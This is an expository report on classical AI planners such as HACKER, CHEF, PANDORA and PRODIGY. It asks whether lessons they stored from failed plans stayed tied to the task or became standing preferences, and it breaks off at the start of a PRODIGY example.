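# Stored failure lessons in classical AI planners, and whether they became standing preferences

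## Plans, failures and the question about stored lessons

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. Given a description of the current state, a goal and a set of possible actions, it looks for a plan, which is a sequence of those actions that leads from the current state to the goal. Most early planners kept nothing from one job to the next. Hammond (1986), in the Yale doctoral thesis *Case-based Planning*, wrote that planners usually discarded their plans after building them and kept no record of how they had recovered from errors.

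From the 1970s on, a handful of systems responded to a failed plan by tracing the cause, repairing the plan, and storing the explanation or the repair for later tasks. Here, a lesson means anything that a system stores because of a failure and uses on later tasks. The builders wanted lessons to make their programs better at a job. They seldom asked whether a program with enough lessons might also end up with something like likes and dislikes of its own.

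### Goals, steps and side effects

Suppose a traveller is flying to a conference, and three colleagues on the same flight have booked a taxi into town. Her goal is to reach the hotel with them and have clothes for the week. Her plan has six steps: pack a suitcase, check it in, fly, collect it, walk to the taxi rank, and get into the taxi.

Each step has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the step can work. She can get into the taxi only if she is at the rank while the taxi is still there. Each step also has effects, and some of these are side effects, results that were not a reason for choosing the step. She checks the suitcase so that it will arrive, but a side effect is that she has to wait at the baggage carousel for forty minutes. If the taxi leaves after twenty minutes, a side effect of the second step has destroyed a precondition of the last step, even though each step on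 its own went as it should.

A failure explanation is a causal account of which steps and conditions produced the failure. In a 1980 article, Schank, a Yale researcher on language and memory, recalled his strict rule for writing down such causal chains. Actions can result only in states, and only states can enable actions. Under this rule, the traveller's chain runs from checking the bag (an action) to the bag being in the hold (a state), then through the unloading and the wait to her absence from the taxi rank, which blocks the last action. To build this chain, a program needs a domain theory, meaning its rules about what actions do and what causes what. A program with no rule about how long bags take to arrive could record that the traveller missed her taxi, but it could not explain why.

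*Case-based planning* (Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann, 2006) describes two standard ways to search for a plan. A planner can move through possible states of the world, where each action leads from one state to another, or through unfinished plans, where each move turns one partly ordered plan into another. In both cases, the planner gradually refines a plan that begins more or less empty.

### Planning from old cases

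Hammond thought that people rarely plan this way. A surgeon recalls earlier operations and adapts them to the patient, and someone driving home from work takes a familiar route. Case-based planning similarly reuses stored cases, each a record of one past problem and its solution. Cox and colleagues note that a case can contain only the initial state, the goal and the plan that worked. Richer cases also record how the program arrived at the plan, or conditions under which adapting it may fail.

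The approach assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that problems tend to recur (Leake 1996, *CBR in Context*). Leake opens with the example of a two-year-old whose father asks which way to turn at a crossing. The child picks the way they went to the supermarket the day before and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." Leake treats this as the plain reuse of an old plan, but the child may also have chosen that way because of wanting a donut.

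The standard description, from Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), divides the process into four stages: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. For a traveller planning a second conference trip, the stages would go roughly as follows.

1. **Retrieve.** She recalls the most similar earlier trip.
2. **Reuse.** She takes over its plan and adapts it, with a new city and warmer clothes.
3. **Revise.** She tries the plan out. If it fails, she looks for the cause and repairs the plan.
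4. **Retain.** She keeps whatever seems likely to help next time, and files it where she will find it.

Revision depends on feedback, which can come from the world, a teacher or a simulation, and can be slow. Aamodt and Plaza point out that a medical treatment may take months to show its result, and that a system can meanwhile keep the case in memory as long as it marks the case as unevaluated.

Lessons enter memory during retention. Leake lists several things a system may keep after a failure. It can store the repaired solution as a new success. It can store information about the failure itself, as a warning or as data to analyse once more is known. It can also change its indexes, the features it uses to file and find cases or lessons. For the traveller, these would be a plan with a smaller bag, a memory of the missed taxi, and a new habit of asking before she packs whether anyone will be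 waiting for her.

The choice of index determines when a program retrieves a lesson. Choosing features by how often they recur can produce bad generalisations, as Schank and Leake (1989) show in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*. Their example is IPP, a program that read newspaper stories about terrorism and generalised from them. After reading about two bombings in India that each killed two people, IPP concluded that bombings in India always kill two people. Schank and Leake propose using the causal explanation to choose the features instead. The time of day is probably irrelevant to a car breakdown, but it may matter a great deal to a crash at two in the morning if that is when the bars close.

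### Schank's failed expectations

The idea that failure should reorganise memory owes most to Schank's book *Dynamic Memory* (1982). His group had earlier explained everyday understanding by scripts. Schank and Abelson (1995), in *Knowledge and Memory*, define a script as what a person expects to happen next, step by step, in a familiar situation such as a restaurant meal. Each script was separate from the others. But in 1979 the psychologists Bower, Black and Turner found that people who had read stories about visits to the dentist and to the doctor confused the two in memory, which should not happen if the mind keeps a separate script for each. Separate scripts also could not explain why someone whose doctor refuses a credit card will expect the dentist to refuse it too, since nothing learned in one script would carry over to another.

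Schank therefore broke scripts into smaller scenes that many situations share. Visits to the doctor and the dentist use the same paying scene, so a surprise in one changes what the person expects in the other. Memory stores the surprise under the structure that gave the wrong prediction. His 1980 article describes a Boston restaurant where customers pay before they eat. A diner who later finds another restaurant like it is reminded of the first and uses that memory to predict what will happen next.

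ALFRED, a program by Schank's colleague Christopher Riesbeck, applies this mechanism to arguments about economics. In Schank and Leake's account, the program accepted a case for government control of credit cards because the cards accounted for $55 billion of credit, which its everyday rules counted as a lot. After reading a second argument that gave total credit as $1.23 trillion, ALFRED dropped its conclusion and stored the episode as an exception under the rule that had caused the mistake. Later it read that a small gasoline tax would cut consumption by 100,000 gallons a day. This conflicted with its expectation that a small tax has a small effect, so ALFRED retrieved the credit-card episode. That cut is small compared with daily consumption of over 6 million gallons. Comparing the two failures could suggest a better rule, which is to judge an amount only when there is something to compare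 it with.

An expectation failure is any mismatch between prediction and outcome. Leake distinguishes it from the failure of a plan. When a plan that should have worked does not, the system has failed at its task and has also predicted wrongly. The failed task gives it a reason to find a plan that works, and the wrong prediction gives it a reason to learn to anticipate such problems. A plan can also succeed beyond anything the system predicted, in which case no task has failed but there is still something to learn. Schank (1996), in *Information Is Surprises*, makes the same point with the example of a diner, who wants to know why when the food is bad and also when it is extraordinarily good. A plan can also fail without an expectation failure, as when a passenger runs for a connection she fully expects to miss and misses it.

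Hammond built on this, arguing that a failed plan showed the planner's knowledge of the world was faulty and needed repair as much as the plan did. Read literally, this is a theory about beliefs, in which the system learns to predict better and its goals stay the same. But a changed prediction can alter behaviour on many later occasions, and an outside observer may find that hard to distinguish from a change in goals.

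### Two travellers with the same history

In the taxi example, the traveller waits at the baggage carousel, her colleagues leave without her, and she pays for a second taxi. On her next trip with them, she packs a small bag and takes it into the cabin. The change could have two quite different explanations.

She may have learned that a checked bag makes her late for a ride that won't wait. In that case she takes hand luggage when she travels with others, but still checks the big suitcase on a solo trip, when no one is waiting and her evening is free. Or she may have come to dislike checking bags. Then she takes only a cabin bag on the solo trip too, even if she has to leave her good shoes at home and the airline would check the suitcase for free. Someone who saw her only on trips with colleagues couldn't tell which had happened, because she takes hand luggage on those trips either way.

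A *task-bound lesson* applies only when its recorded cause threatens a goal of the current task. A *standing preference* is a tendency to seek or avoid something that persists across tasks, whether or not the reason for it still holds. Some behaviour falls between the two. A traveller might always take only hand luggage out of habit, without disliking the baggage carousel, and check a bag again as soon as someone suggested it. So it is more useful to ask three separate questions about each system than to give it one label.

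When a lesson comes up depends on how it is indexed. A lesson that the traveller files under "someone is waiting for me" won't come up on most trips, while one filed under "airport" will come up on all of them. Schank's theory favours broad indexing. In the 1980 article he held that an intelligent understander stores experiences as generally as possible, so as to use them often. That is sensible advice for a learner, but it can also spread a narrow lesson well past its original reason. Breadth alone doesn't make a lesson a preference, though, since a rule such as "lock the car" applies almost everywhere because its reason does.

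**Does the lesson change the means or the end?** If the lesson is task-bound, the traveller still wants to reach the hotel with her colleagues, and the small bag is a means to that end. Her ends have changed if she will now give up other things she cares about just to avoid the carousel. A program's use of the label "goal" doesn't show which kind of lesson it has stored, because the "goal" may serve only the current task. For example, the cooking planner CHEF, as Prasangsit (1999) summarises it in *Planning from Memory*, adds a goal to avoid any failure it predicts.

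**How does the system withdraw the lesson when its reason is gone?** Suppose the airport speeds up its baggage handling, and bags now reach the hall before the passengers do. If the traveller stored the explanation along with the lesson, she can examine it and find that one step no longer holds. Many systems store less. Aamodt and Plaza describe programs that strengthen the tie between a feature and a case when the case proves useful and weaken it when it does not. The strength of the tie is stored as a number, without a reason that anyone could examine, so only further outcomes will change it. A traveller who avoids checking bags won't get those outcomes, so she won't learn that the carousel has become quick.

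These questions come from this report. Schank, Hammond and others who built such programs at the time mainly asked how a program could understand, plan and learn. The answers therefore have to come from what each program stored and did, and some will be inferences that the program's author never drew.

The question has come up again because agents built on language models now record lessons from failed tasks and carry them into later ones. People disagree about whether these lessons give an agent lasting aims or only better ways of doing what it is asked to do.

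## HACKER and the first critics built from bugs

HACKER, which Gerald Sussman built for his doctorate at MIT, was an early program that learned from failed plans. It plans by writing small computer programs for a simulated hand that moves toy blocks around a table. A failed plan is therefore a program with a bug, and HACKER learns by debugging. Sussman (1973) presents it in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* as a problem solver that improves with practice.

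HACKER keeps a library of procedures, which Sussman calls the Answer Library, and files each one under a description of the problems it solves. Given a new problem, it searches the library first, and if nothing fits, it writes a program from more general knowledge about blocks and programming. It checks the draft against its critics, which are stored tests built from earlier bugs, and then runs it in careful mode, a simulation that monitors for bugs. When a bug appears, HACKER classifies it, patches the program and tries again. It may then generalise the working program and add it to the library.

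### Writing a program by repairing one

Sussman (1973) describes HACKER's first problems in *Progress Report*. The hand can lift only one block at a time, so it can't lift a block that has another on top. A block can go on another only if there is room. HACKER starts with one short program for putting block X on block Y. A comment in the program lists the requirements that X has a clear top and Y has space for X.

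Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, C is on A, and someone asks HACKER to put A on B. The move fails with an error about the block on top of A. HACKER goes back to the comment, finds that A's top is not clear, and inserts code to clear it. It has no routine for clearing a block, so it writes one from the definition of a clear top, which is that nothing is on the block. The routine moves whatever is on the block somewhere else, in this case to the table. It does this by calling the program that HACKER is repairing, so it can also clear a block with a whole tower on it. HACKER gets this general routine from one example with a single block in the way.

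HACKER keeps its facts about blocks separate from its programming tricks, such as how to write code for a goal with several parts. Sussman hoped that perhaps fifty tricks would cover almost all programming knowledge. Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, show the advantage of stating lessons in terms of programs. In their example, a program has to put a blue block on a green one that has a pyramid on top. It takes the pyramid off and sets it down on the blue block, which it then can't lift. HACKER's remedy is to protect the conditions that the main goal depends on before it works on a subgoal. This is more general than a rule against putting anything on a block that is about to move.

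Protection is a temporary mark on a fact, and any action that would undo the fact triggers an error. According to Tate's *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver* (1975), HACKER protects a precondition until it has carried out the action that needs it, and protects one part of a larger goal until all the parts are done. In Minsky and Papert's example, the blue block has to stay clear only until the hand has moved it. After that, HACKER can put a pyramid on it.

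### A tower in the wrong order

Sussman describes what happens when A, B and C are all on the table and someone asks for a tower with A on B and B on C.

1. HACKER's trick for a goal with several parts is to write code for each part in the order given and to protect each result. The draft therefore puts A on B first and B on C second.
2. The first step works, and HACKER protects the fact that A is on B.
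3. To move B, the hand needs B to be clear. The program tries to put A back on the table, and the protection stops it.
4. HACKER traces back from the error. Moving A to some other place would break the protection too. Making room on C first wouldn't help, because B would still have A on top of it. So the second step can't work while A has to stay on B.
5. HACKER then looks for the source of that restriction. It finds that A has to stay on B only because the program did that part first, so it swaps the two parts.

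The new program puts B on C and then A on B. This kind of bug is called PREREQUISITE-CLOBBERS-BROTHER-GOAL. The prerequisite is that B must be clear, and achieving it destroys the "brother goal" of having A on B. The repair moves the offending step ahead of the step it would undo.

Sussman had not yet coded the debugging knowledge when he wrote the progress report, so the steps above describe his design. Tate gives a similar outline. When an action breaks a protection, HACKER examines a trace of the simulated run and compares it with known types of trace that can cause such trouble. If it finds a match, it makes the corresponding change and runs the program again.

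Swapping the parts isn't always enough. In a problem now called the Sussman anomaly, the goal is the same tower, but C starts on top of A. If HACKER puts A on B first, it gets the same bug as before. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of a pile of three, and the hand can't clear A without taking B off C again. As Tate describes it, HACKER responds to this second violation by letting the plan break the protection. The resulting plan takes five moves, although three would do: put C on the table, B on C, and A on B. HACKER can't find the shorter plan by swapping the two goals, because clearing A is part of getting A onto B but has to happen before B goes on C. Tate's own planner, INTERPLAN, could reorder smaller steps like this one.

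### What HACKER keeps

After the first tower problem, HACKER has a corrected program for building a tower from any three blocks. It can use this program whenever someone asks for such a tower.

A critic stores the bug itself. Tate writes that HACKER can remember traces that caused difficulties and were not of a known type, so that it can avoid them in later problems. A critic for the tower bug would check a draft for a step that puts a block on top of one that a later step has to move. HACKER could then swap the steps before the hand moved anything. This would help with goals HACKER has no program for yet, such as a tower of four.

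Critics also add work for the planner, which has to run their checks. Miller (1975), in *The Evolution of Procedural Knowledge*, asked whether programmers could compile a critic for every known bug and pass all programs through them. He doubted it, because some bugs are so rare, and take so much work to test for, that waiting for the error is more efficient.

Miller also noted that HACKER tended to generalise too far when it replaced the particular values in a program with variables. In his example, a child writes a program to draw a triangle with sides of 120 units and turns of 120 degrees. To make the size adjustable, the child replaces every 120 with the same variable, so the program draws a proper triangle only when the side is 120. According to Miller, some of HACKER's bugs come from the way it constructs programs, but it does not use that fact. It can repair a tower program without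 changing the trick that put the steps in the wrong order.

HACKER sometimes revises a patch that works. In another of Sussman's examples, the task is to put A and B side by side on C. HACKER puts A in the middle of C, its default for stability, which leaves no room for B. Its first patch pushes A to one side. But HACKER also checks for any block that moves twice with nothing else moving in between, since the block should have gone to the right place the first time. After the run finishes, HACKER finds the step that put A down and rewrites it to put A at the side immediately. Sussman's reason was partly practical, since HACKER might have had to push a small tower if the task had also called for a block on top of A.

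### Hammond's objections

Hammond, whose own planner CHEF also learned critics, made two criticisms of HACKER in 1986. The first was that the same stored critic both recognises a problem and supplies the repair. A planner that separates diagnosis from repair can diagnose a failure and then choose among several repairs.

This is fair to the critics but less fair to the debugging that produces them. In the tower example, HACKER determines why the second step can't succeed and rules out two other ways around the problem before it changes anything. When it lacks space on a block, it has two possible explanations to test, clutter and bad arrangement, each with its own remedy. But once HACKER has a change that matches a known type of bug, it can apply that change without repeating this reasoning.

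Hammond's second criticism was that HACKER stores its plans only by their goals, so it has to rebuild a faulty plan before it can recognise the problem. Sussman's examples support the claim about storage. HACKER finds its programs by descriptions such as "put X on Y" or "build a tower of X, Y and Z", which don't mention the bugs the programs avoid.

If someone asks HACKER for another three-block tower, it can retrieve the corrected program and skip the faulty one. If someone asks for a four-block tower, it has to write a new program, and its trick for goals with several parts again puts the steps in the order given, which recreates the fault. A critic can find the bug only once there is a draft to check. The faulty draft wastes little work with a few blocks, but it could waste much more if it took a long time to build. Hammond instead stored each failure under the features that predict it,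 so that a warning comes before the planner chooses a plan.

### A goal to stay dry

PANDORA, which Robert Wilensky developed at Berkeley in the early 1980s, had a standing goal to stay dry. If it has to fetch a newspaper from outside in the rain, the usual plan is to walk out and pick it up, but PANDORA predicts that this would make it wet. It then creates a temporary goal to resolve the conflict, and can meet that goal by adding a raincoat to the plan.

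The temporary goal ends with the conflict, but the goal to stay dry remains. It would come up again if PANDORA had to post a letter in the rain, even though nobody mentioned staying dry in either request. Wilensky called such goals preservation goals. This one fits the definition of a standing preference, since it persists across tasks and gives the planner something to avoid in each. But PANDORA had the goal because its designers put it there, not because it had learned from getting wet.

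Hammond's complaint about planners that recover from an error and then forget the recovery also applies to PANDORA. It could solve the newspaper problem and still have to work out the raincoat solution again for the letter. PANDORA had a lasting aim that did not come from a stored lesson, so a classical planner could have a standing preference it had never learned.

Sussman built into HACKER a check for blocks that move twice. The check has a limited resemblance to a standing preference because it applies whatever HACKER is building. However, it concerns how HACKER does a job and doesn't rank one arrangement of blocks above another.

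### How far HACKER's lessons reach

Some of HACKER's lessons come up very often. Its program for putting one block on another is part of many larger programs, so they all include the clearing step from the first example. But HACKER first tests whether a block is already clear and moves nothing if it is, so it applies the lesson only when the reason for it holds.

The other two patches have no such check. The tower program always puts B on C first, and the side-by-side program always puts A at the edge of C, even when C is wide enough to hold both blocks with A in the middle. Each change affects only the program that HACKER repaired. In other tasks, HACKER still places a single block in the middle of the block below it.

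All of these lessons change how HACKER reaches its goal. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C both before and after the repair, and HACKER only changes the order of the building steps. In Sussman's examples, HACKER never refuses to build a tower, or builds a worse one, to avoid a bug it has met before. Protection does make it avoid certain actions, but only until the protected fact is no longer needed.

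HACKER has no routine way to withdraw a lesson it no longer needs. Minsky and Papert explain that a patched program stays as it is until a new error leads to another patch. The reason for the patch may still be recorded, because HACKER comments each piece of code with its purpose. But in Sussman's examples, HACKER consults these comments only when something has gone wrong.

Suppose someone replaced the hand with one that could lift two blocks at once. HACKER could then put A on B and move the pair onto C. But its old program would still work, so no error would make HACKER check the comments again, and it would go on building the tower from the bottom up.

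## What CHEF's lessons did to later dishes

CHEF, Hammond's planner for Szechwan cooking, made each new dish by adapting a stored recipe and then tested the result in a simulation. If the dish failed, CHEF worked out the cause, repaired the recipe and stored the repaired version. It also stored predictors, which are sets of features that signal the failure when they appear together in a new request. If the repair was simple and concerned a single ingredient, it also stored a critic that could make the same repair in other recipes. CHEF began with ten recipes and made about twenty more, and readers can follow a lesson from one dish to the next in Hammond's list of them.

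Hammond gives the total number of dishes as twenty-one but lists twenty. Eight of those came out wrong at first and needed a repair. In nine others, CHEF predicted a failure it had encountered before and avoided it. The remaining three had no problems.

### From beef and broccoli to kirsch

In the first failure, juice from the beef in a beef and broccoli stir-fry made the broccoli soggy. The repaired recipe cooks the broccoli alone for three minutes, takes it out, cooks the beef, and puts the broccoli back for the last half minute. When someone asked for chicken with snow peas, CHEF predicted the same failure, because its predictor covers any meat stir-fried with any crisp vegetable. It added the goal of avoiding that failure to the request and looked for a recipe that met that goal.

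CHEF already had a recipe for chicken stir-fry with peanuts, which shared an ingredient with the request, while its beef and broccoli recipe shared none. Hammond writes that without the prediction, CHEF would have started from the chicken recipe and the snow peas would have gone soggy. Instead, it started from the beef and broccoli recipe, replaced both ingredients and added a step to bone the chicken. CHEF's search ranks the goal of avoiding a predicted failure above every ingredient and below only the type of dish, because the part of CHEF that edits recipes can easily replace beef with chicken but can't work out that the vegetable has to cook separately.

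The next request of this kind was for chicken and broccoli. CHEF now had two recipes with the right remedy, and it chose the chicken and snow peas, which needed only one ingredient swapped.

CHEF applied the lesson from its strawberry soufflé more widely, to soufflés with other ingredients. The strawberry soufflé fell because juice from the crushed berries upset the balance between liquid and leavening, so CHEF raised the number of egg whites from five to six. It stored two predictors of the failure, one for fruit in a soufflé and one for liquid spice. The first warned of the failure when someone asked for a raspberry soufflé, and the second when someone asked for a soufflé with kirsch, a liqueur that CHEF classes as a liquid spice. Both times CHEF started from the strawberry recipe and avoided the failure.

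CHEF copied the amount of extra egg white as well as the idea of adding it. The strawberry soufflé contains a cup of berries and the kirsch soufflé only a tablespoon of liqueur, yet both have six egg whites. The kirsch soufflé passed CHEF's simulated test, so the extra egg white did no harm that CHEF could detect.

CHEF applied a lesson from the beef failure to a dish with no meat, and the reason for the lesson still held. Its explanation of that failure had traced the trouble to liquid in the pan, so it had stored a second predictor for liquid seasoning with a crisp vegetable. A request for a broccoli stir-fry with soy sauce matched this predictor, and CHEF predicted soggy broccoli. It took the beef and broccoli recipe, removed the beef and doubled the soy sauce to four tablespoons. The new recipe cooks the broccoli for three minutes before any liquid goes in. It no longer takes the broccoli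 out of the pan, since there is no beef to cook in the meantime.

The prediction was therefore reasonable, but the predictor is somewhat broader than the cause because it leaves out cooking time. Under CHEF's rule, vegetables turn soggy only when they stir-fry for more than two minutes with liquid in the pan. One of the ten starting recipes, broccoli with tofu, contains soy sauce and rice wine, but the broccoli stays crisp because it cooks for just two minutes.

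If someone had asked for that same dish and mentioned the soy sauce, the predictor would have given a warning, and CHEF would have looked for a recipe labeled as avoiding soggy vegetables. CHEF attaches that label to recipes it has repaired and to later recipes made from them, such as the chicken and snow peas. The tofu recipe was neither, so CHEF would probably have adapted the beef and broccoli, or a recipe made from it, instead.

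CHEF's hot beef dish also led it to store a predictor that differed from the cause of the failure. To make the dish hot, CHEF added red pepper, and then salt to bring out the pepper. The salt dried out the meat as it cooked, so CHEF moved the salt to the end. It stored the combination of red pepper and meat as the predictor, although the salt did the damage. This makes sense because CHEF has to give its warning before it plans anything, and a request for a hot dish specifies the heat but not the salt. CHEF used the prediction to make a hot chicken dish correctly the first time, but the same warning would come up for a peppery dish that needed no salt.

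### Duck fat and egg white

CHEF made its first duck dumplings by replacing the pork in an older recipe, and they came out greasy. It added a step to clean the fat from the duck, then stored the step under duck as a critic, along with the reason that duck is fatty. When someone asked for duck with pasta, CHEF predicted the grease but had no pasta recipe that dealt with it. It adapted a dish of noodles and pork called Ants Climb a Tree, and the critic added the cleaning step.

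CHEF then received a request for chicken dumplings. It started from the duck dumpling recipe and removed the cleaning step along with the duck, since the reason for that step was gone. The finished recipe goes straight from boning the chicken to grinding it. CHEF kept the critic for future duck dishes.

Hammond asked CHEF for a chocolate soufflé when it had only strawberry soufflé recipes to adapt. CHEF left out the strawberries but kept the sixth egg white, which was there only to offset their juice, so the soufflé came out dry. CHEF repaired it by going back to five egg whites, the number in the vanilla recipe from which it had made the strawberry soufflé.

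CHEF stored these two lessons with different safeguards. A predictor checks its conditions against every new request and gives a warning only if all of them hold. CHEF applies a learned critic even more narrowly, only if it has predicted the problem and the chosen recipe doesn't already avoid it. The critic is also labeled with the ingredient it concerns, so CHEF can identify which step to remove when a recipe no longer uses that ingredient.

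The recipe lists the sixth egg white only as part of "six egg whites", with nothing to connect it to the strawberries. CHEF labels the whole recipe as one that avoids a fallen soufflé, but it uses the label to find the recipe, which it can also find simply because it is a soufflé. The part of CHEF that then edits the recipe bases its changes on the type of dish and the ingredient to be added. Hammond designed this part to be simple. It links new steps to old ones without working out what they will do, and relies on the simulation afterwards to catch mistakes.

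CHEF could reuse many of its repairs only by reusing the recipes that contained them. It didn't turn a repair into a critic if several ingredients together caused the failure, or if the repair depended on particular steps in the recipe. One such repair was splitting the cooking of the beef and broccoli into two rounds. Hammond's examples of learned critics are all simpler: cleaning the fat from duck, marinating seafood, and shelling shrimp before marinating them.

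The simulation caught the problem with the chocolate soufflé because too much egg white ruins a soufflé. It would not have caught a harmless leftover from an earlier recipe, because CHEF looks for causes only after a failure and never searches a successful recipe for unnecessary steps. Hammond concedes that it can therefore miss needlessly complicated plans. He thought this would not matter much, since CHEF starts from simple recipes and adds only what a new goal requires. The chocolate soufflé is a counterexample, because it inherited an egg white that had been added for a goal it did not have. If the sixth egg white had merely been wasteful, CHEF would have kept adding it to chocolate soufflés, much as HACKER would keep building its tower from the bottom up even with a hand that made this order unnecessary.

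### Fish with peanuts

In one dish, CHEF's repairs themselves caused new failures.

1. CHEF had learned that stir-frying brings out a taste of iodine in fish. Its fish recipe dealt with this by marinating the fish in rice wine.
2. Someone asked for fish with peanuts. CHEF added peanuts to the fish recipe, and salt to bring out their taste. The salt brought out the iodine again.
3. CHEF added more rice wine to cover the iodine. The extra liquid made the fish crumble as it cooked.
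4. CHEF replaced some of the wine with crushed ginger, which hides the iodine without adding liquid.

The finished recipe has one tablespoon of rice wine, the same as the plain fish recipe, plus a chunk of ginger.

The original lesson about rice wine was correct, but it had worked in a dish without salt. CHEF predicted that the fish would taste of iodine and chose a recipe that dealt with it. The resulting dish still tasted of iodine because the recipe's label showed only that the recipe had once avoided the problem, and adding salt changed the conditions under which it did so.

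The second repair was also a reasonable response to the failure it addressed. CHEF's explanation covers what has gone wrong so far, so any new problem the repair causes shows up only when CHEF runs the recipe again. By the last step, the explanation was specific enough for CHEF to search its library of cooking actions for one that removes the taste of iodine without adding liquid, and marinating in ginger met both conditions.

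CHEF didn't have to repeat this process when someone asked for shrimp with peanuts. It predicted that salt would affect the taste of the seafood and that the marinade would make the shrimp too slippery to shell, as it had in an earlier dish. It started from its fish with peanuts recipe, which already had the ginger, rather than from a shrimp recipe. It then used a critic to put the shelling before the marinating. The plan thus drew on lessons from two dishes, one stored in the recipe and the other in a critic.

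### Whether CHEF came to avoid anything

CHEF marked duck as a source of grease in all circumstances, but still made duck pasta when someone later asked for it. It didn't reject an ingredient or replace it with a safer one in any of the twenty dishes. According to Hammond, CHEF could alter goals it had generated itself, but it never altered the goals it was given. It did rank "avoid soggy vegetables" above "include chicken", but only to choose a recipe to start from, and it added the chicken afterwards.

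These lessons are task-bound by the definitions used so far. CHEF adopts the goal of avoiding grease because the current request includes duck, and the goal is satisfied once the fat is gone. The extra egg white stayed in the recipe after the reason for it was gone, but that is hard to call a preference. CHEF had no goal of using more egg white, gave up nothing to get it, and removed the extra as soon as the soufflé came out dry.

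Past failures give CHEF something closer to a lasting bias in how it compares ingredients. If it has no recipe for an ingredient, it looks for one with a similar ingredient, normally comparing taste first, then texture, size and colour. If a feature has caused failures, CHEF compares that feature first, starting with the one that has caused the most if there are several. In Hammond's example, CHEF needs a recipe to adapt for shrimp and has one for red fish and one for crawfish. It once had trouble because crawfish have shells, so it now compares texture first and chooses the crawfish recipe, which includes shelling.

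This bias comes from a count of past failures, and CHEF applies it without checking whether what caused them could also cause problems in the new dish. CHEF could therefore give weight to texture when taste mattered more. The bias makes CHEF more likely to start from a recipe that can handle shellfish, but it doesn't make CHEF avoid them.

### Chosen requests and a simulated kitchen

Hammond chose the requests to show what CHEF could do. Some were meant to cause failures, and others tested whether CHEF had learned from them. He left out many dishes CHEF could have made because they were only minor variations. The nine avoided failures therefore show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would help with requests someone else picked. He also didn't give the same twenty requests to a version of CHEF without its lessons, which would have shown how many failures the lessons prevented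 and how many they caused. The lessons caused the chocolate soufflé failure, and a different order of requests could have produced more like it.

CHEF tested its recipes in a simulator, without anyone cooking them. Hammond remarks that they had at least passed "the test of a machine's hallucination of the world". The simulator worked out the result of each step from rules such as "meat sweats when it is stir-fried". CHEF then used the same rules to diagnose failures, so, as Hammond points out, it could always explain what had gone wrong.

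It also meant that the explanation fitted the simulated kitchen exactly. If the simulator made the broccoli soggy by applying two rules, CHEF could trace the failure back to those two rules. A planner in a real kitchen has no such guarantee, because its rules don't determine how the food behaves. The twenty dishes therefore can't show what CHEF would do with a wrong explanation, but CHEF's design gives a fairly good idea.

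Suppose a cook follows CHEF's first beef and broccoli recipe on a very hot stove, where the meat juice boils off at once. The broccoli still goes soggy because she washed it and put it in the pan wet. CHEF has a rule about meat juice but none about washing, so it attributes the sogginess to the beef, and its repair is to cook the broccoli separately. If she adds wet broccoli again, it goes soggy again, which at least gives CHEF evidence that the repair was not enough.

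But if the cook happens to dry the broccoli the second time, the new recipe works. CHEF stores it, along with a predictor that attributes the failure to meat. From then on, CHEF cooks meat and crisp vegetables separately whenever someone asks for both. These dishes all succeed, but they can't show that the beef was harmless, because CHEF no longer cooks the two together.

CHEF is especially vulnerable to wrong explanations because it learns from a single failure. Hammond counts this as a strength, and it is one when the explanation is correct. Programs that learn by comparing many examples need far more experience and pick up coincidences, but later examples can correct them because an irrelevant feature will eventually be missing from one. CHEF has no similar way to test its explanation. Its failures change its store of recipes, predictors and critics, but not the causal rules behind its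 explanations, so a wrong rule would keep producing wrong lessons.

Researchers who later built another case-based cooking planner raised a related objection, that a planner should learn from unexpectedly good results as well as failed plans. This matters when a planner has explained a failure wrongly, because the evidence against a false warning is usually a success. If the cook ignored CHEF, stir-fried the beef and broccoli together and found the broccoli crisp, CHEF would check the result for failures, find none, and keep its predictor. A planner that also noticed good surprises would have a reason to re-examine the predictor.

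## How PRODIGY proved search rules from its failures

PRODIGY, a planner that Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton began at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, learned from single failures, as CHEF did. CHEF had no way to check that its explanation of a failure was right, but PRODIGY tried to prove each lesson from its existing knowledge.

CHEF fails with a finished recipe, but PRODIGY fails earlier, while it is still planning. It makes a choice, finds that no plan can follow from it, and goes back to try another. Even if the steps it considers would be disastrous, "the world does not suffer", as Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995) put it in *Integrating Planning and Learning*. A dead end only wastes time, but a large search can contain many of them. PRODIGY's lessons are control rules, which select, reject or rank options so that the next search takes less time.

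### Learning from a proof

PRODIGY uses explanation-based learning. An explanation-based learner takes one example, works out why it is an instance of some concept, and turns the explanation into a rule for recognising other instances. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1989), in *Explanation-based learning*, contrast this with programs that look for what many examples have in common.

The learner needs a target concept (the thing it should learn to recognise), a domain theory and an example. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich describes a program whose target concept is "safe to stack". Its example is an object with volume 3 and density 2 sitting safely on an object with volume 5 and density 4.

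1. The program proves from its theory that the example fits the concept. The upper object weighs 3 × 2 = 6 and the lower one 5 × 4 = 20, and a lighter object can safely go on a heavier one.
2. It keeps the facts that the proof used and drops the rest, such as the colour of the objects.
3. It replaces particular objects and numbers with variables wherever the proof still works without them. The proof doesn't need the weights to be 6 and 20, only the first to be smaller than the second.
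4. It stores the result as a rule: x can go on y if volume(x) × density(x) < volume(y) × density(y).

These are the weakest conditions under which the same proof holds. The proof also prevents the kind of mistake that Miller found in HACKER, which could replace two unrelated 120s, such as a side length and an angle, with the same variable. The two numbers have different roles in a proof, so the learner treats them separately.

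Minton's version of the method starts from the target concept and rewrites its parts the way the proof expanded them. It gives the same rule, and Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Minton's 1988 book on PRODIGY, found this version easier to understand and program.

The conditions are the weakest only for the particular proof they came from. Etzioni and Minton point out in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* that the learner may miss a more general rule, and that in practice its rules often keep irrelevant features of the example. Suppose the theory also included a rule that anything can safely go on a steel table. A program that had seen only the example above would have learned the rule about weight, but would still have to work out the steel table case from scratch.

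### A dead end in a workshop

PRODIGY's target concepts describe its own search. One of them is failure, a choice that cannot lead to a solution. The example below adapts a rule for a different planner, UCPOP, from *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL* (Kambhampati, Katukam and Qu, 1995).

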